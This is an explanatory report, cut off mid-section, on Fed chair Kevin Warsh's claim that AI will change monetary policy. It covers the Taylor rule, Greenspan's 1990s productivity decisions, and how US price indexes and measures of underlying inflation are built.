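# Kevin Warsh's claim that artificial intelligence will change monetary policy

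## What Warsh said in October 2026, and how the Fed sets interest rates

Kevin Warsh is the chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States. On 16 October 2026 he said in Bangkok that artificial intelligence (AI) will "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy", the way central banks use interest rates to keep prices stable. He was talking about the Fed's tools, and he expects AI to help central banks read inflation much better than they do today. He also makes an older claim about the economy itself, that AI will raise productivity (the output of an hour's work) and so, over time, let the economy grow faster without higher inflation.

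Before joining the Fed, Warsh worked at the bank Morgan Stanley and advised President George W. Bush, according to *IMF&World Bank*, by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์, 2026). He joined the Fed's board at 35, becoming the youngest governor in its history, and served through the global financial crisis. President Donald Trump appointed him chairman in 2026. The Miami Herald's *IMF urges Fed caution on inflation* reports that he took the oath on 22 May.

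Fed officials now write "super intelligence", or SI, for what almost everyone else calls AI. The usage follows from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), as Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy papers across the executive branch, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The order defines the new term as US law already defines "artificial intelligence", as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. A Fed speech about SI is therefore about ordinary AI, whereas AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine that outdoes people in nearly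 every field.

### The conversation in Bangkok

Warsh spoke in a public conversation with Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. When Georgieva raised the state of the world economy, Warsh answered that he tries to look out of the window. According to InfoQuest's account, he said that people in business and policy dwell on the past, and on data they think are current but that describe what has already happened. He said he would like to know what 2027 and 2028 will bring, but that nobody is a perfect forecaster. The Fed had looked ahead in this way at its September meeting and would do so twice more before the end of the year.

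His remark about AI and monetary policy grew out of the same complaint. Central banks, he said, distill information from all over the world, and in the United States they get some of it from official statistics from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. His most widely shared sentences spread through a post by the reporter Nick Timiraos, which 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reproduced in *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made*. Warsh said that "we torture data with old-fashioned models" to find the underlying trend of inflation, and predicted that "not so long from now, it won't be torture."

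*Уорш* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), from the Russian business news agency Prime, quotes more of the passage in translation. Warsh said central banks will soon have both practically all the world's information and new analytical tools for working through it, and he thought this would change monetary policy deeply. The agency adds that he expects central banks to process large amounts of information faster and to tell real economic signals from late or distorted ones.

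Warsh's exact wording matters for testing his claim. Timiraos summed it up as a change "by improving forecasts", but that phrase is Timiraos's own. In the sentences he quoted, Warsh was speaking of underlying inflation, the lasting and general part of inflation without one-off price jumps. An estimate of underlying inflation describes the present, while a forecast describes the future. Any inflation forecast starts from a view of the current trend, but a method can be good at one and poor at the other. 24/7 Wall St. went further than Warsh had, telling traders that AI would reshape how inflation "gets measured". The two statistical bureaus, not the Fed, compile the price indexes, and Warsh was talking about how to interpret them.

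Warsh gave no timetable beyond "not so long from now", named no AI system, and did not say that AI would set interest rates.

Warsh said more about the economy, and was more cautious. He called AI "probably the most consequential change" of his lifetime to the US and world economies, as China Daily (2026) reports in *Fed chief warns of 'bumpy' AI ride as job impact unclear*. He also said a central banker has "got to recognize this as a shock", a term economists use for good events as well as bad ones. ABC News (2026), in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy*, explains the concern that companies' heavy spending on chips and data centers can push up prices in general unless new goods and services arrive to match the demand. Warsh said AI is "obviously" affecting demand before supply, according to a Reuters report that the Taipei Times printed as *Warsh optimistic about US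 resilience* (2026). In the medium term, he expects what Prime quotes him as calling a positive supply shock, a change that lets the economy produce more from the same resources.

Warsh said the path from here to there would be "very bumpy", partly because people do not yet understand the technology well, and partly because nobody knows which companies will make money from AI or what will happen to investors who bet on the wrong ones. He did not claim to know how AI would affect employment over the next 12 or 18 months. He said that the Fed had set up a task force on AI, productivity and jobs, and that it was not the Fed's place to pick winners and losers. He gave no indication of the next interest-rate decisions, saying, "I don't prejudge meetings."

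### A claim about tools and a claim about the economy

In *IMF ชวน “เควิน วอร์ช” ไขโจทย์ AI เปลี่ยนโลก*, the Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026) sums up the conversation by saying that AI will change both the real economy and the way central banks conduct policy. These two claims need quite different evidence.

The claim about tools is about the Fed's own use of AI. It is true if AI systems can estimate underlying inflation, or forecast inflation, so much better than existing methods that the Fed makes different decisions. A slight improvement over an old model in a research paper would not justify the word "fundamentally". The claim also does not imply that interest rates should be higher or lower, because a better forecast could support either.

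In the claim about the economy, AI is something the Fed must respond to. The claim bears directly on the level of interest rates, and evidence for it would have to come from productivity, prices, wages and investment. It also matters politically because Trump has repeatedly demanded lower rates, as Almazora (2026) notes in *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*. If the economy can grow faster without inflation, that is an argument for lowering them.

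Either claim could be true without the other. AI might give the Fed excellent forecasts but do little for productivity outside a few industries, or it might transform production while inflation stayed as hard to predict as ever. The claims are also in some tension, because forecasting models, old and new, learn from the past. The more AI changes the economy in the way Warsh expects, the less the economy will resemble its past and the harder it will be to forecast.

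### From a committee vote to prices in the shops

Congress has given the Fed two main goals, stable prices and maximum employment. The Fed defines stable prices as 2 percent annual inflation in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). News reports more often quote inflation in the consumer price index (CPI), which usually runs a little higher. ABC News compared the Fed's target with September 2026 CPI inflation of 3.7 percent, which somewhat overstates how far inflation was above the target.

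The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates and has eight scheduled meetings a year. Twelve people vote: the seven governors in Washington, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and four of the other eleven regional bank presidents, who take turns. Warsh chairs the committee but has only one vote, so his theories about AI change policy only if a majority of the voting members accept them.

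The FOMC sets a range for the policy rate, also called the federal funds rate, which is the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. In September 2026 the committee raised the range by a quarter point, to 3.75 to 4 percent. The Fed keeps the market rate inside the range mainly by paying interest on the money that banks hold with it, since banks have little reason to lend to one another for less than the Fed pays.

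Rates on credit cards and many business loans follow the policy rate within weeks. Mortgage rates and bond yields depend on where lenders expect the policy rate to go over several years, so they can move before the FOMC acts. Forward guidance, a central bank's statements about its likely future decisions, therefore affects them by itself, which is why investors notice that Warsh has avoided giving any since May.

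Higher borrowing costs lead some families to put off buying a house or a car, and some firms to shelve an expansion. They also tend to lower share prices and strengthen the dollar, which makes imports cheaper. Firms with fewer customers then raise their prices more slowly, but they also hire fewer people and give smaller pay rises. The Fed's goals can therefore conflict, because the weaker demand that brings inflation down also reduces employment.

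All of this takes time because firms usually finish buildings they have started, families with fixed-rate mortgages pay the same until they move, and many businesses revise their prices only once or twice a year. ABC News puts the delay at several months, which is fair for the first effects on spending. Common estimates for the full effect on inflation are about one to two years, and the delay varies a lot from one episode to the next.

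A vote in October 2026 therefore has much of its effect on prices in late 2027. The information available to the officials voting is also already old. The September price index came out in mid-October, and statisticians keep revising national output figures for years. A forecast has to cover both the period since the last reliable figures and the period until the decision affects prices.

In the autumn of 2026, gasoline was pushing up CPI inflation because the war with Iran had disrupted oil supplies since February. If this part of the increase was going to fade by itself within a year, a rise in the policy rate would have its main effect after the problem was gone, and people would lose jobs for little benefit. But if firms and workers had begun to build inflation of 3 or 4 percent a year into their prices and pay claims, waiting a year to make sure would mean a year of high inflation, plus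 another year or so before the late rate increase worked. A reading of 3.7 percent is consistent with both cases. To choose between them, the FOMC needs an estimate of underlying inflation, which Warsh says the Fed now gets by torture.

### The Taylor rule

A committee that knew the trend of inflation would still have to decide how high to set the policy rate. Economists approach that question using a few quantities that nobody can observe directly.

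Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. If an economy's potential output is 30 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services a year and it produces 30.3 trillion, the gap is plus 1 percent. Firms then run short of workers and equipment, and prices rise faster. The neutral rate, which economists write as r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. If a loan charges 5 percent interest while prices rise by 3 percent, its inflation-adjusted rate is about 2 percent. Economists infer potential output and the neutral rate from output, inflation and interest rates, and they sometimes revise their estimates heavily years later.

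In 1993 John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, combined these quantities in a formula for the policy rate. Taylor fixed the neutral rate at 2 percent. If it can take other values, the Taylor rule reads:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5 × gap

Here i is the policy rate and π is inflation, both in percent, and 2 is the inflation target. The sum r* + π is the policy rate that would be neutral at today's inflation. To this the rule adds half a point for every point of inflation above 2 percent, and half a point for every percent by which output exceeds potential. With a neutral rate of 1, inflation of 3.5 and an output gap of zero, the result is

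1 + 3.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0 = 5.25 percent.

Inflation appears in the formula twice, so a rise of one percentage point in inflation raises the policy rate by one and a half points. If the policy rate rose only as much as inflation did, the real cost of borrowing would stay the same and demand would not weaken.

Taylor's formula closely matched what the Fed did between 1987 and 1992, but the FOMC has never committed to following it. Fed economists calculate it, along with several variants, as a point of comparison. The 5.25 percent in the example is well above the 3.75 to 4 percent that the FOMC chose in September 2026. That gap alone does not show that the committee made an error, because the example's inputs are round numbers and the result depends heavily on them. If underlying inflation is 2.5 percent instead of 3.5 percent, the rule gives 3.75 percent. A one-point disagreement about underlying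 inflation therefore changes the result by 1.5 points, or six of the Fed's usual quarter-point steps. A tool that did nothing but reliably settle such disagreements would be a large gain.

AI's effects on the economy enter the rule through its other terms. An investment boom raises actual output relative to potential, and a gap of plus 1 percent would raise the interest rate in the example from 5.25 to 5.75 percent. If AI later raises potential output faster than spending grows, the gap turns negative, and at minus 1 percent the rule gives a rate of 4.75 percent. But faster productivity growth may also raise the neutral rate, r*, because firms with profitable projects want to borrow more and households that expect to be richer save less. A rise in r* from 1 to 2 percent adds one percentage point to the interest rate, twice what a gap of minus 1 percent subtracts. Whether AI warrants lower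 or higher interest rates depends on the size and order of these effects, and in Bangkok Warsh took a position only on the order.

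## The 1990s: Alan Greenspan, computers and interest rates

The Fed has had to judge the size and order of such effects before. In the second half of the 1990s, American firms were spending heavily on computers and unemployment was falling. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman from 1987 to 2006, persuaded his colleagues to leave the policy rate alone because he thought workers were becoming more productive than the official figures showed. Warsh's claim about the economy relies on this episode. Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* quotes him as expecting Greenspan's decision to "become central to the Federal Reserve and other big central banks". Greenspan died in June 2026 at 100, a month after Warsh took office. The day after Greenspan's death, KBC Bank published *Warsh* (2026), with a headline about the new chairman's wish to repeat "Greenspan's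 trick of ignoring a productivity boom".

### The meeting of September 1996

The policy rate had been 5.25 percent since January 1996, and by August unemployment was down to 5.1 percent. Fed staff thought inflation would start to rise if unemployment fell below a threshold between 5.5 and 6 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). If that estimate was right, employers were already short of workers, so wages would rise faster and then prices would too.

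A substantial minority of the FOMC wanted to raise the rate. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported a split that month between the governors in Washington, who were willing to test the idea that the economy had changed, and the heads of most of the regional Fed banks. *Can Congress sway the Fed?* (Arena, 1996) reported that, on the eve of the meeting, most economists expected a rise. Seventy-eight members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had urged Greenspan not to approve one.

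Greenspan had been working towards his view for years. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) traces it through the committee's verbatim transcripts. In December 1992 he suggested that computers were finally making businesses more productive because good software had arrived, and he cited Microsoft's share price as a sign of this. At the time, the staff estimated trend productivity growth at about 1 percent a year. In December 1995 he drew on the work of the economic historian Paul David, who had shown that factories needed a very long time to reorganize themselves around electric power. Greenspan said computers might be following the same path, though nobody would be sure for another five to ten years. He admitted that the productivity figures gave him little support, mainly because "the data are lousy".

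He relied instead on profits and on conversations with company executives. Pay was rising somewhat faster and firms told him they could not raise prices, yet profit margins were holding up or widening. That was possible only if workers were producing more per hour.

In 1996 Greenspan asked Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, two economists on the Fed's staff, to break down the official productivity figures. They subtracted the output and hours of corporations from those of business as a whole. The remainder was mostly partnerships and the self-employed, such as law firms and doctors' practices, where output per hour had apparently been falling by about half a percent a year for two decades. In their breakdown by industry, productivity in legal services fell by almost 3 percent a year between 1977 and 1994. Yet the owners' share of the income had held steady, which is hard to reconcile with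 twenty years of declining efficiency.

Corrado and Slifman suspected that the price indexes overstated inflation. Statisticians know fairly well how much revenue lawyers take in, but to estimate how much legal work it bought, they have to divide it by an index of legal fees. If the index overstates the rise in fees, the amount of work can appear to shrink. Corrado and Slifman calculated that if productivity had stayed flat in the service industries where it had reportedly fallen, national productivity growth would have been nearly half a percentage point a year higher than reported, and inflation lower by the same amount.

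Some economists answered that the error might cancel out. Manufacturers had begun to outsource cleaning and legal work, so the figures might overstate productivity in manufacturing as much as they understated it in services. The Minneapolis Fed later judged this kind of explanation unlikely for unincorporated businesses, because insurance agents and doctors' offices mostly do not sell to corporations.

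The argument appears in the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996) for 24 September, which call the long decline in these businesses "implausible" and conclude that true productivity growth was probably higher than measured. The members were far from sure what this implied. Many business contacts had told them that if costs kept accelerating, firms would eventually pass them on to customers, however fast productivity grew. The committee voted 11 to 1 to hold the rate, but kept a formal bias towards raising it. Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Fed, dissented because long periods of scarce labor had led to inflation in the past.

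Janet Yellen, then a governor, was among the eleven who voted with Greenspan that day. This differs from what The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, calls the standard story, in which Greenspan was the hero who stopped unnecessary rate increases against the opposition of colleagues such as Yellen. Several other members found the decision close. They could wait because inflation had not risen and they expected any rise to be small and gradual.

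The first official estimates made Greenspan look wrong. According to the St. Louis Fed, they showed annual productivity growth falling from 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later. The revised estimates show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 percent over the same period.

### From productivity to prices

Productivity affects inflation mainly through unit labor costs, the amount firms pay in wages and benefits for each unit of output. If a worker costs 30 dollars an hour and makes ten parts an hour, the unit labor cost is 3 dollars. It rises when pay rises and falls when the worker makes more parts, so that approximately:

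growth in unit labor costs = growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity

If pay grows by 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent, unit labor costs grow by 2.5 percent, and firms that add a constant markup to their costs raise prices at the same rate. If productivity growth doubles to 3 percent and pay growth stays at 4 percent, unit labor costs grow by only 1 percent. Something close to this happened in 1998, when hourly compensation at nonfinancial corporations rose 4 percent and productivity 3.8 percent, as Anderson and Kliesen report. Unit labor costs therefore rose just 0.2 percent.

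Firms can use the saving to slow their price increases or to increase their profits. Either way, employers who earn more from each hour of work want to hire, and as unemployment falls workers can ask for higher pay. Once pay growth reaches 5.5 percent, unit labor costs are growing by 2.5 percent again, despite the faster productivity growth. If pay growth climbs steadily to that rate over three years, unit labor costs end up a little over 2 percent lower than they would have been, which is a lasting gain. The danger is that productivity growth then drops back to 1.5 percent while pay keeps rising by 5.5 percent, so that unit labor costs grow by 4 percent a year.

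Mismeasurement alone could not have justified Greenspan's decision, as The American Prospect pointed out. If the official statistics understated productivity, they understated what the economy was producing and what it could produce by the same amount, so the output gap was no different from what everyone thought. The error that Corrado and Slifman found went back two decades, and an error of constant size does not explain why 5 percent unemployment would have been safer in 1996 than in 1986. That required a recent rise in productivity growth, with wages slow to respond. Their work made Greenspan's belief in such a rise harder to dismiss, but the evidence for it came later, in the revised figures.

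According to the St. Louis Fed, Greenspan also thought workers were not pressing for large raises because they feared losing their jobs to automation. That would have delayed the catch-up in wages regardless of productivity growth.

### Interest rates from 1995 to 2000

The table gives annual averages for inflation and unemployment. Productivity growth is in today's revised figures, rounded to whole numbers.

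| Year | Productivity growth (%) | CPI inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) | Changes in the policy rate (percentage points) | Rate at year's end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.6 | +0.5 in February; −0.25 in July and December | 5.5 |
| 1996 | 3 | 3.0 | 5.4 | −0.25 in January | 5.25 |
| 1997 | 2 | 2.3 | 4.9 | +0.25 in March | 5.5 |
| 1998 | 3 | 1.6 | 4.5 | −0.25 in September, October and November | 4.75 |
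| 1999 | 4 | 2.2 | 4.2 | +0.25 in June, August and November | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | +0.25 in February and March; +0.5 in May | 6.5 |

For three years, the Fed's results were about as good as a central bank could want. Unemployment fell well below the range its staff considered safe, and inflation fell too. The Fed raised interest rates only once between February 1995 and June 1999. It also cut them six times, but not because of computers. The St. Louis Fed attributes the cuts of 1995 and early 1996 to forecasts of a sharp slowdown, and those of 1998 to financial crises in Asia and Russia and the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

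Then the Fed changed course while productivity was still growing fast, because the committee had come to worry that demand would grow faster than supply. In June 1998 Greenspan said that faster productivity growth raised the profits investors expected, which pushed up share prices, and that households spent more because they felt richer. Donald Kohn, the Fed's director of monetary affairs, showed the committee a simulation in which productivity growth rose by one percentage point for a decade. Investment and consumption jumped at once because firms and families expected higher incomes, but supply grew only gradually. Inflation-adjusted interest rates had to rise to keep prices in check, which in the Taylor rule means a higher neutral rate.

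Alfred Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, used the same reasoning in May 1999 to ask for an immediate rate increase. Greenspan resisted a little longer. In October he complained that the staff's models assumed a constant rate of productivity growth, although the actual rate had been climbing since 1997, and had therefore predicted too much inflation and too little growth year after year. He conceded that even if he was right, pay would eventually rise faster than productivity, just later than otherwise. By May 2000 he was recommending a half-point increase, to 6.5 percent, while remarking that there was little evidence of inflation picking up.

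Consumer prices rose faster in 2000, largely because the price of oil had roughly tripled since early 1999. Technology shares began to fall in March 2000, and by October 2002 the Nasdaq index had lost more than three quarters of its value. A recession began in March 2001. The Fed cut the policy rate to 1.75 percent by the end of that year and to 1 percent in June 2003. Productivity kept growing through the recession, which is unusual, so Greenspan's judgement about the technology held up even after the share prices based on it had fallen.

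Anderson and Kliesen conclude that the risk the committee took in the 1990s turned out very well, and that it sometimes made mistakes because it relied on forecasts from faulty models. The episode partly supports Warsh's complaint about old-fashioned models. But Greenspan improved on the models with hunches, informal reports from companies and a careful look at how the statistics were made, and he could not have proved his case when he needed to.

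### The argument over the parallel

Warsh's case for lower rates, which he made before he became chairman, compares AI to the computers of the 1990s. Axios' *Why the AI economy might not be 1990s redux* (2025) reports that members of the Trump administration, including the White House adviser Kevin Hassett, have made the same comparison. Many critics accept that AI may raise productivity but disagree with Warsh about how Greenspan responded to the productivity gains of the 1990s. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that Greenspan's insight was a reason to hold off on raising rates, and that Greenspan had not proposed slashing them. The economist Dario Perkins complained in the same article that Warsh and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, remember the Greenspan of 1995 and 1996 and "overlook the hawkish 1999/2000 variant".

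Interest rates in the two periods support the critics. In 1997 the policy rate was 5.5 percent and CPI inflation was 2.3 percent, so the inflation-adjusted rate was about 3 percent. In the autumn of 2026, even after the September increase, the policy rate was barely above CPI inflation of 3.7 percent. Part of the difference may not reflect looser policy, because, as the St. Louis Fed cautions, most estimates of the neutral rate are lower now than they were then. Even so, rates were already high enough to restrain demand when Greenspan held off raising them.

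Greenspan also started with lower inflation than the Fed faces in 2026. The Fed had no official target in 1996, but PCE inflation was already close to 2 percent, and CPI inflation without food and energy was 2.8 percent and falling slowly, according to Greenspan (1996), *The Federal Reserve's semiannual monetary policy report*. If his hunch had been wrong, inflation would have risen from low to moderate. A similar mistake in 2026 would add to inflation that has been above target for years, and families and firms might stop expecting it to fall.

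Other forces besides computers also held prices down. The dollar strengthened from 1995 onwards and made imports cheaper. Greenspan (1997), in *Testimony before U.S. Senate Budget Committee*, called imports a "safety valve" for an economy running near its limits. In early 1998 the Fed's research director listed imports alongside productivity among the things restraining prices. Oil was also very cheap in 1998. Axios adds globalization and demography, and notes that both are now in retreat. Nobody can say exactly how much of the low inflation was due to productivity, but a productivity boom without such help would restrain prices less than the 1990s suggest.

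An August commentary in Fortune (2026) defended the parallel, arguing that the Fed should not raise rates in response to every price pressure from building AI infrastructure, because higher rates can also discourage the investment that future supply depends on. It cites a 2018 paper by Patrick Moran and Albert Queralto, who showed that monetary policy can affect later productivity by changing firms' incentives to innovate. This is a serious argument for patience in raising rates, but a weaker one for cutting them, since AI companies were not short of money in 2026.

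Oxford Economics' *Can Fed’s new chair Warsh pull off a Greenspan?* (2026) mostly accepts that supply is expanding in a similar way to the 1990s, but warns that cutting rates significantly could overheat the economy and feed bubbles. Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* credits Greenspan with reading the economy correctly and sees a danger of misjudging the financial risks, both then and now. The economist Bernard Connolly is harsher, arguing that both Greenspan and Warsh misunderstood the importance of timing and sequence.

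Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes Goolsbee's argument, made in May 2026, that the effect of a productivity boom on interest rates depends on whether people expect it. An unexpected boom, as in 1995, raises supply before people spend the gains, which leaves room for lower rates. If everyone expects the boom, as in 1999, firms and households spend ahead of it, and rates may have to go up. The enormous investment in data centers, the high price of AI shares and Warsh's remark in Bangkok that AI is "obviously" affecting demand before supply all suggest that the current boom is widely expected. This puts the economy of October 2026 closer to 1999 than to 1995.

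## How the Fed estimates underlying inflation, and why its forecasts failed in 2021

If AI spending has pushed demand ahead of supply, as spending on computers did in 1999, underlying inflation should be rising. Fed economists estimate underlying inflation from price indexes, using statistical models and averages that discount unusual price changes, because it can't be measured directly. Warsh compared this work to torture in Bangkok.

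Before he became chairman, Warsh accused the Fed of wavering between fashionable inflation measures and of relying on models that misjudged how government spending affects prices, according to MNI's *Warsh Could Reshape Fed On Rates, Communication*. Better software would help with some of these problems more than others, and the most basic problem is the quality of the price data.

### Collecting the prices

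Every month the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects about 100,000 prices of goods and services and about 8,000 rents, mostly by visit or telephone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). The bureau publishes the CPI about two weeks after the month ends. The Bureau of Economic Analysis then builds the PCE index, which the Fed uses for its inflation target, largely from the same prices but with different weights, and publishes it about two weeks later. The CPI is normally final when published, apart from its seasonal adjustment, while PCE figures change for years as fuller data arrive.

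Rents are the slowest part. The bureau divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys one panel each month, so it checks each home's rent every six months. If rents in this month's panel have risen 3 percent since the last survey, the bureau takes the sixth root of 1.03 and records a rise of about 0.5 percent for the month. The latest figure therefore includes increases that tenants began paying up to six months earlier. Most tenants in the sample are also in the middle of a lease, so the index reacts slowly when landlords raise rents for new tenants. The bureau uses the same survey to estimate what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Tenants' rents and this estimate together make up about a third of the CPI.

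When a shop has closed or will not answer, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the missing price, which statisticians call imputation. It prefers to use prices of the same item in the same area, a method its *Imputation* calls "home cell". If there are none, it uses prices of less similar items or prices from other places. As a last resort, it carries forward the last price it collected. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reports that the second of these methods accounted for 36 percent of imputed prices in August 2025, up from 9 percent in February. These are shares of imputed prices, not of all prices in the index.

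The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no survey prices for October 2025 because the federal government had shut down for lack of funding from 1 October to 12 November. According to the bureau's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, it carried September's prices forward for goods and services. For rents, it had to use those from April, when it had last surveyed the October panel, so the index showed no rise in rents for October.

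The problem disappeared for most goods in November, when the bureau resumed collecting prices, but it lasted half a year for rents. Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics recalculated the rent indexes using several other methods of filling the gap. In March 2026 the official 12-month increase in tenants' rents was 2.6 percent, while their alternatives gave 2.8 to 3.1 percent. For homeowners, the official figure was 3.1 percent and the alternatives gave 3.4 to 3.7 percent. The differences disappeared in April 2026, when the bureau surveyed the missing panel again.

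The same arithmetic implies the opposite error the following winter. The official rent levels for November 2025 to March 2026 remain too low, so 12-month increases measured from them will be too high. Given the weight of housing, this could add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to CPI inflation from November 2026 to March 2027. The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (2026) explains that October 2026 has no official 12-month rate because there is no index for October 2025 to compare it with. The shutdown also left gaps in the spending surveys that determine how much each item counts in the CPI. For one of these surveys, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about two thirds fewer reported purchases than usual for August and September 2025.

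The bureau decided against filling the October gap with a statistical forecast, partly because untested, last-minute judgement might have looked like manipulation, and partly because a new method requires public notice and a comment period. Even an AI system that estimated missing prices well would face the same hurdles.

Response rates were falling long before the shutdown. The Congressional Research Service describes a two-decade decline for both the goods and services survey and the rent survey, with a sharper drop during the pandemic and a partial recovery since. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* finds that the response rate for the goods and services survey has been leveling off. The record low that made news, 64 percent in November 2025, was for the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate.

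The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that response rates are a poor guide to bias in a price index, because bias depends on whether the missing answers differ from the ones the bureau receives. Some rates are low by design. The bureau doubles its clothing sample and prices each half only in season, so many clothes always count as missing, according to its *Response Rates for the Consumer Price Indexes*. Rents are a more serious case, because the survey gets no answer for roughly 40 percent of its observations. Loewenstein, Montag and Verbrugge (2026), in *Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter*, found that homes with missing answers differ systematically from the others. But housing inflation came out much the same when they filled the gaps using the type of building or how long the tenant had lived there.

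The bureau has also been shrinking. It had 1,846 employees in July 2026, 20.5 percent fewer than in fiscal year 2024, according to *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026). Its budget has also fallen 20.5 percent since 2009, after inflation, and the administration has asked Congress for a further cut of 5.7 percent. Twelve of the 36 leadership posts were vacant. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025 because he was displeased with revisions to the jobs figures, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025).

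To save money, the bureau stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo in 2025 and suspended about 15 percent of its sample, on average, in the other 72 areas. It calculated that leaving out the three cities would have changed 12-month inflation by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but that calculation does not cover the larger cut elsewhere. Smaller samples mostly make the indexes for single items and cities more erratic, and some of these random errors cancel out in the national average.

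Warsh hopes to rely less on these surveys. According to Axios' *How Kevin Warsh is rewiring the Fed* (2026), he wants real-time information from retailers, banks and other companies to become a better guide to inflation and growth. The bureau has already begun using such data, and in 2025 it replaced its survey of car leases with transaction records bought from a vendor. Such records are fast and detailed, but a company can change or withdraw them, and they cover only its own customers, so someone still has to check them against a representative sample.

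Each known defect in the price index distorts measured inflation by far less than one percentage point, the size of the disagreement about underlying inflation that would change the interest rate the Taylor rule prescribes by 1.5 points. Even if every price in the index were correct, economists would still have to judge which price changes would last.

### Core inflation, trimmed means and medians

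The oldest method is to leave out food and energy, whose prices swing with harvests and wars, and the result is called core inflation. In August 2026 the CPI was 3.4 percent higher than a year earlier, but core CPI inflation was 2.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Energy prices had risen 16.3 percent, which accounts for about one percentage point of the overall increase.

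Core inflation always excludes food and energy, so a jump in the price of used cars or air fares still affects it. Researchers at the regional Fed banks therefore also calculate averages that leave out whichever prices moved most that month.

Take a basket of five items on which people spend equal amounts, with prices that change over a year by −2, 1, 2, 3 and 16 percent. The ordinary mean is

(−2 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 16) / 5 = 4 percent.

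A trimmed mean drops the largest fall and the largest rise and averages the rest:

(1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 percent.

The median, the change in the middle of the list, is also 2 percent. If the item that rose by 16 percent is gasoline and none of the others is food or energy, core inflation is the mean of the other four, or 1 percent. The same five prices give an inflation rate of 4, 2 or 1 percent, depending on the measure. Under the Taylor rule, the policy rate would be 4.5 percentage points higher with inflation at 4 percent than at 1 percent.

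Some items in a real basket account for more spending than others, so statisticians trim by share of spending. The Dallas Fed's trimmed mean for PCE inflation leaves out the items with the smallest price increases, which make up 24 percent of spending, and those with the largest, which make up 31 percent. It cuts more from the top because equal cuts would normally put it above actual PCE inflation. The Cleveland Fed publishes a median and a trimmed mean for the CPI.

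Which figure is best depends on what happens next. If gasoline prices fall back within a year, the mean of 4 percent will have overstated underlying inflation. If truckers, airlines and farmers pass on their fuel costs, the trimmed mean and the median will rise only after prices in the middle of the list do. Because these two measures discount extreme price changes, they filter out isolated shocks but are slow to reflect a general rise in prices that begins with a few items.

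Another method is to count the items whose prices are rising fast. In his speech *In Our Time*, given at the Fed's Jackson Hole conference on 28 August, Warsh (2026) split the PCE index into its 199 components. He reported that the prices of 54 percent of the goods and services had risen by more than 3 percent over 12 months. The average was 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic, and the peak after the pandemic was about 77 percent. Measured over the last six months alone, the figure was 49 percent.

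This is a reasonable test of whether inflation is general, because an oil shock on its own cannot push half of all prices up by more than 3 percent. But Warsh's figure fits poorly with the mild core CPI figure for the same summer. This may be partly because a count ignores how much each price has moved. In a basket of five equal items rising by 1, 1, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.1 percent, 60 percent of the items exceed Warsh's threshold, yet average inflation is under 2.3 percent. In the earlier basket, only one item in five exceeds it, and the average is 4 percent. The count is also sensitive to the choice of threshold, since it would change sharply if many prices that normally rise by 2.9 percent rose by 3.1 percent instead. His figure is good evidence that price increases had become more widespread than before 2020, but weaker evidence of how far inflation was above target.

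The count is also one more measure, and Warsh had criticized the Fed for switching between measures. But he said that PCE inflation, CPI inflation and their core versions all pointed the same way, and he used the count to support them. He gave less weight to wages, which he said had not reliably predicted inflation "for a very long time". Greenspan, by contrast, had started from the gap between pay and productivity.

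### Trend models

A different approach is to look at how inflation has behaved over time. The simplest trend model starts from

inflation = trend + noise,

where the trend drifts slowly and the noise disappears by the next period. Nobody sees the two parts separately. After each new reading, the economist moves the estimated trend by a fraction of the surprise:

new trend = old trend + fraction × (reading − old trend)

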